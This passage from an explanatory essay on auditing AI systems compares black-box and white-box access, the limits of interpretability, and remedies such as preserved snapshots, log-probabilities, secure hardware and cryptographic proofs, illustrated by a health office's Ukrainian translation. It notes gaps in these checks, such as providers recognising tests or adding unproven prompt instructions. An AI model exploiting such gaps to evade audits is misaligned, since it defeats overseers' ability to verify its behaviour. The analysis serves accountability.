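*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that a tester who can only query the model has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, and can easily miss a rare failure. With access to the parameters, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards an error, although this is harder for text than for images. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether an unwanted ability returns.

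Internal access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for signs of bias. A tester with white-box access could check whether the model's internal states distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

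*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on what output tests can do. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system and works for any type of model. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. However, it goes too far in treating test results as guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. The two can differ if a fault affects only some of the servers hosting the model, or if the provider recognises the test.

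According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for the office's most urgent question, since reading the parameters wouldn't tell anyone whether a Ukrainian dosing instruction is correct, and an auditor with full access would still need someone who reads Ukrainian. The claim is much weaker for rare failures, hidden causes and training data.

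Developers also worry that auditors could leak valuable parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors write their tests on a mock model, which the developer then runs on the real one. Auditors could also work in secure rooms at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They would be bound by confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Building an interface that is flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers remains an open research problem.

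### Full access does not mean full understanding

Anthropic has complete access to Claude, but its researchers still can't explain most of what it does. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, which had proven difficult, and towards safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

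Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what most neurons respond to is only a start on explaining how they combined to produce one wrong sentence. A law that gave auditors full access would let them investigate the dosing error properly, but couldn't guarantee that they would find the cause.

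### Whether closed models make good research baselines

Researchers compare a new translation method with an existing system, called a baseline. They disagree about whether that system should be a closed hosted model.

The first argument against using closed models as baselines is that nobody can repeat the comparison or extend it to new texts once the provider withdraws the model. The model's training data may also have included the test set, which would make the new method look worse than it is. And if the closed model scores higher, researchers can't tell whether the reason is better training data, more parameters or an extra processing step, so they learn little about how to improve translation.

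However, people buy and use closed models, which are often the best available, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was for many language pairs at WMT 2025. A study that left them out could present a method as an advance when anyone could already buy better translations. New test texts reduce the risk of contamination. If researchers publish a closed model's translations, others can rescore them after the model is withdrawn, though they can't obtain new ones.

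For 2026, the organisers of WMT planned to focus on open-weight models when collecting translations themselves and to include fewer proprietary ones, except for a few language pairs where they wanted more systems for benchmarking. They gave no reason for the change in their announcement. Companies could still enter closed systems in a track without limits on size or openness. Systems in the other track had to have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and their developers had to release those parameters.

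This is a reasonable compromise because closed and open baselines serve different purposes. Buyers need to know how the services now on sale compare, including closed ones. A researcher who claims that a training method improves translation needs a baseline whose training and parameters others can examine. A study that both compares services and makes a claim about a training method needs both kinds of baseline.

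### What each remedy would prove

Several measures could reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust, but they prove different things. A customer could easily mistake proof of a model's identity for proof of its quality.

| Remedy | What it would establish | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved snapshot | Whether the same parameters give the same result later | Whether those parameters produced the original answers |
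| Log-probabilities | How likely the model was to choose another wording | Why it preferred one, and whether the reported figures are true |
| Duty to publish documentation | What the developer says about the model, and who is responsible for a false statement | Whether the statement is true |
| Auditor access | What the inspected copy contains, and something of how it works | Whether customers receive the same copy |
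| Secure hardware | Which software and parameters ran in a protected part of the machine | What happened outside that part |
| Cryptographic proof | That particular parameters produced this output from this input | Whether the output is a good translation |

A preserved snapshot would have helped the office compare its old model with a replacement months after the endpoint closed. The provider could publish a checksum of the parameters when it releases the model, and an auditor could later use it to confirm that the stored file is unchanged. The filters, routing and sampling software would need preserving too.

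Log-probabilities are the simplest improvement. If the office estimates the probability of *мийте* from 100 answers and the true value is 60%, its estimate will usually fall between 50% and 70%. A single reported log-probability of −0.51 gives the 60% directly. But as Zhu and colleagues note, even an API that reports log-probabilities may give only a few, such as those for the five most likely tokens. The office would then not see the probability of the dangerous wording if it ranked sixth.

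Documentation is more useful when it is more detailed. WMT required entrants to its 2026 task to answer questions about their systems, and said it would reject any system without these answers. The answers help readers interpret a ranking, but WMT can't verify most of them from translations. Casper and colleagues consider a brief public description much less informative than full records of training and testing. They also argue that having to keep such records makes developers more careful, because someone may later ask them to justify a decision.

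Secure hardware could connect the model an auditor examined with the one that customers use. In outline, it works like this:

1. A chip calculates a checksum of the software and parameters in its protected area.
2. It signs the checksum with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the checksum with the one for the audited model.
4. The customer sends the leaflet over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the provider can't quietly send it to another model.

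The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either. The provider first publishes a code that commits it to certain parameters without revealing them. With each translation, it sends a proof that those parameters produced those tokens from that prompt, and the customer's program can check the proof without running the model. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than the translation itself.

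Both methods need access to the provider's systems, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this can conflict with privacy, safety or trade secrets. Both also cover only the steps their designers include. If a proof covers the model but not the system prompt, the provider could add an instruction to shorten every leaflet and still produce a valid proof.

A small health office can't demand most of this, but it can ask for a fixed model snapshot, several months' notice before the snapshot is withdrawn, log-probabilities, and a written promise to disclose any text added to its prompts. Several health agencies buying together might also get a contract that provides for an independent auditor. If no provider agrees to such terms, the office can use an open-weight model run by its contractor, as long as the model's Ukrainian translations pass the same tests.
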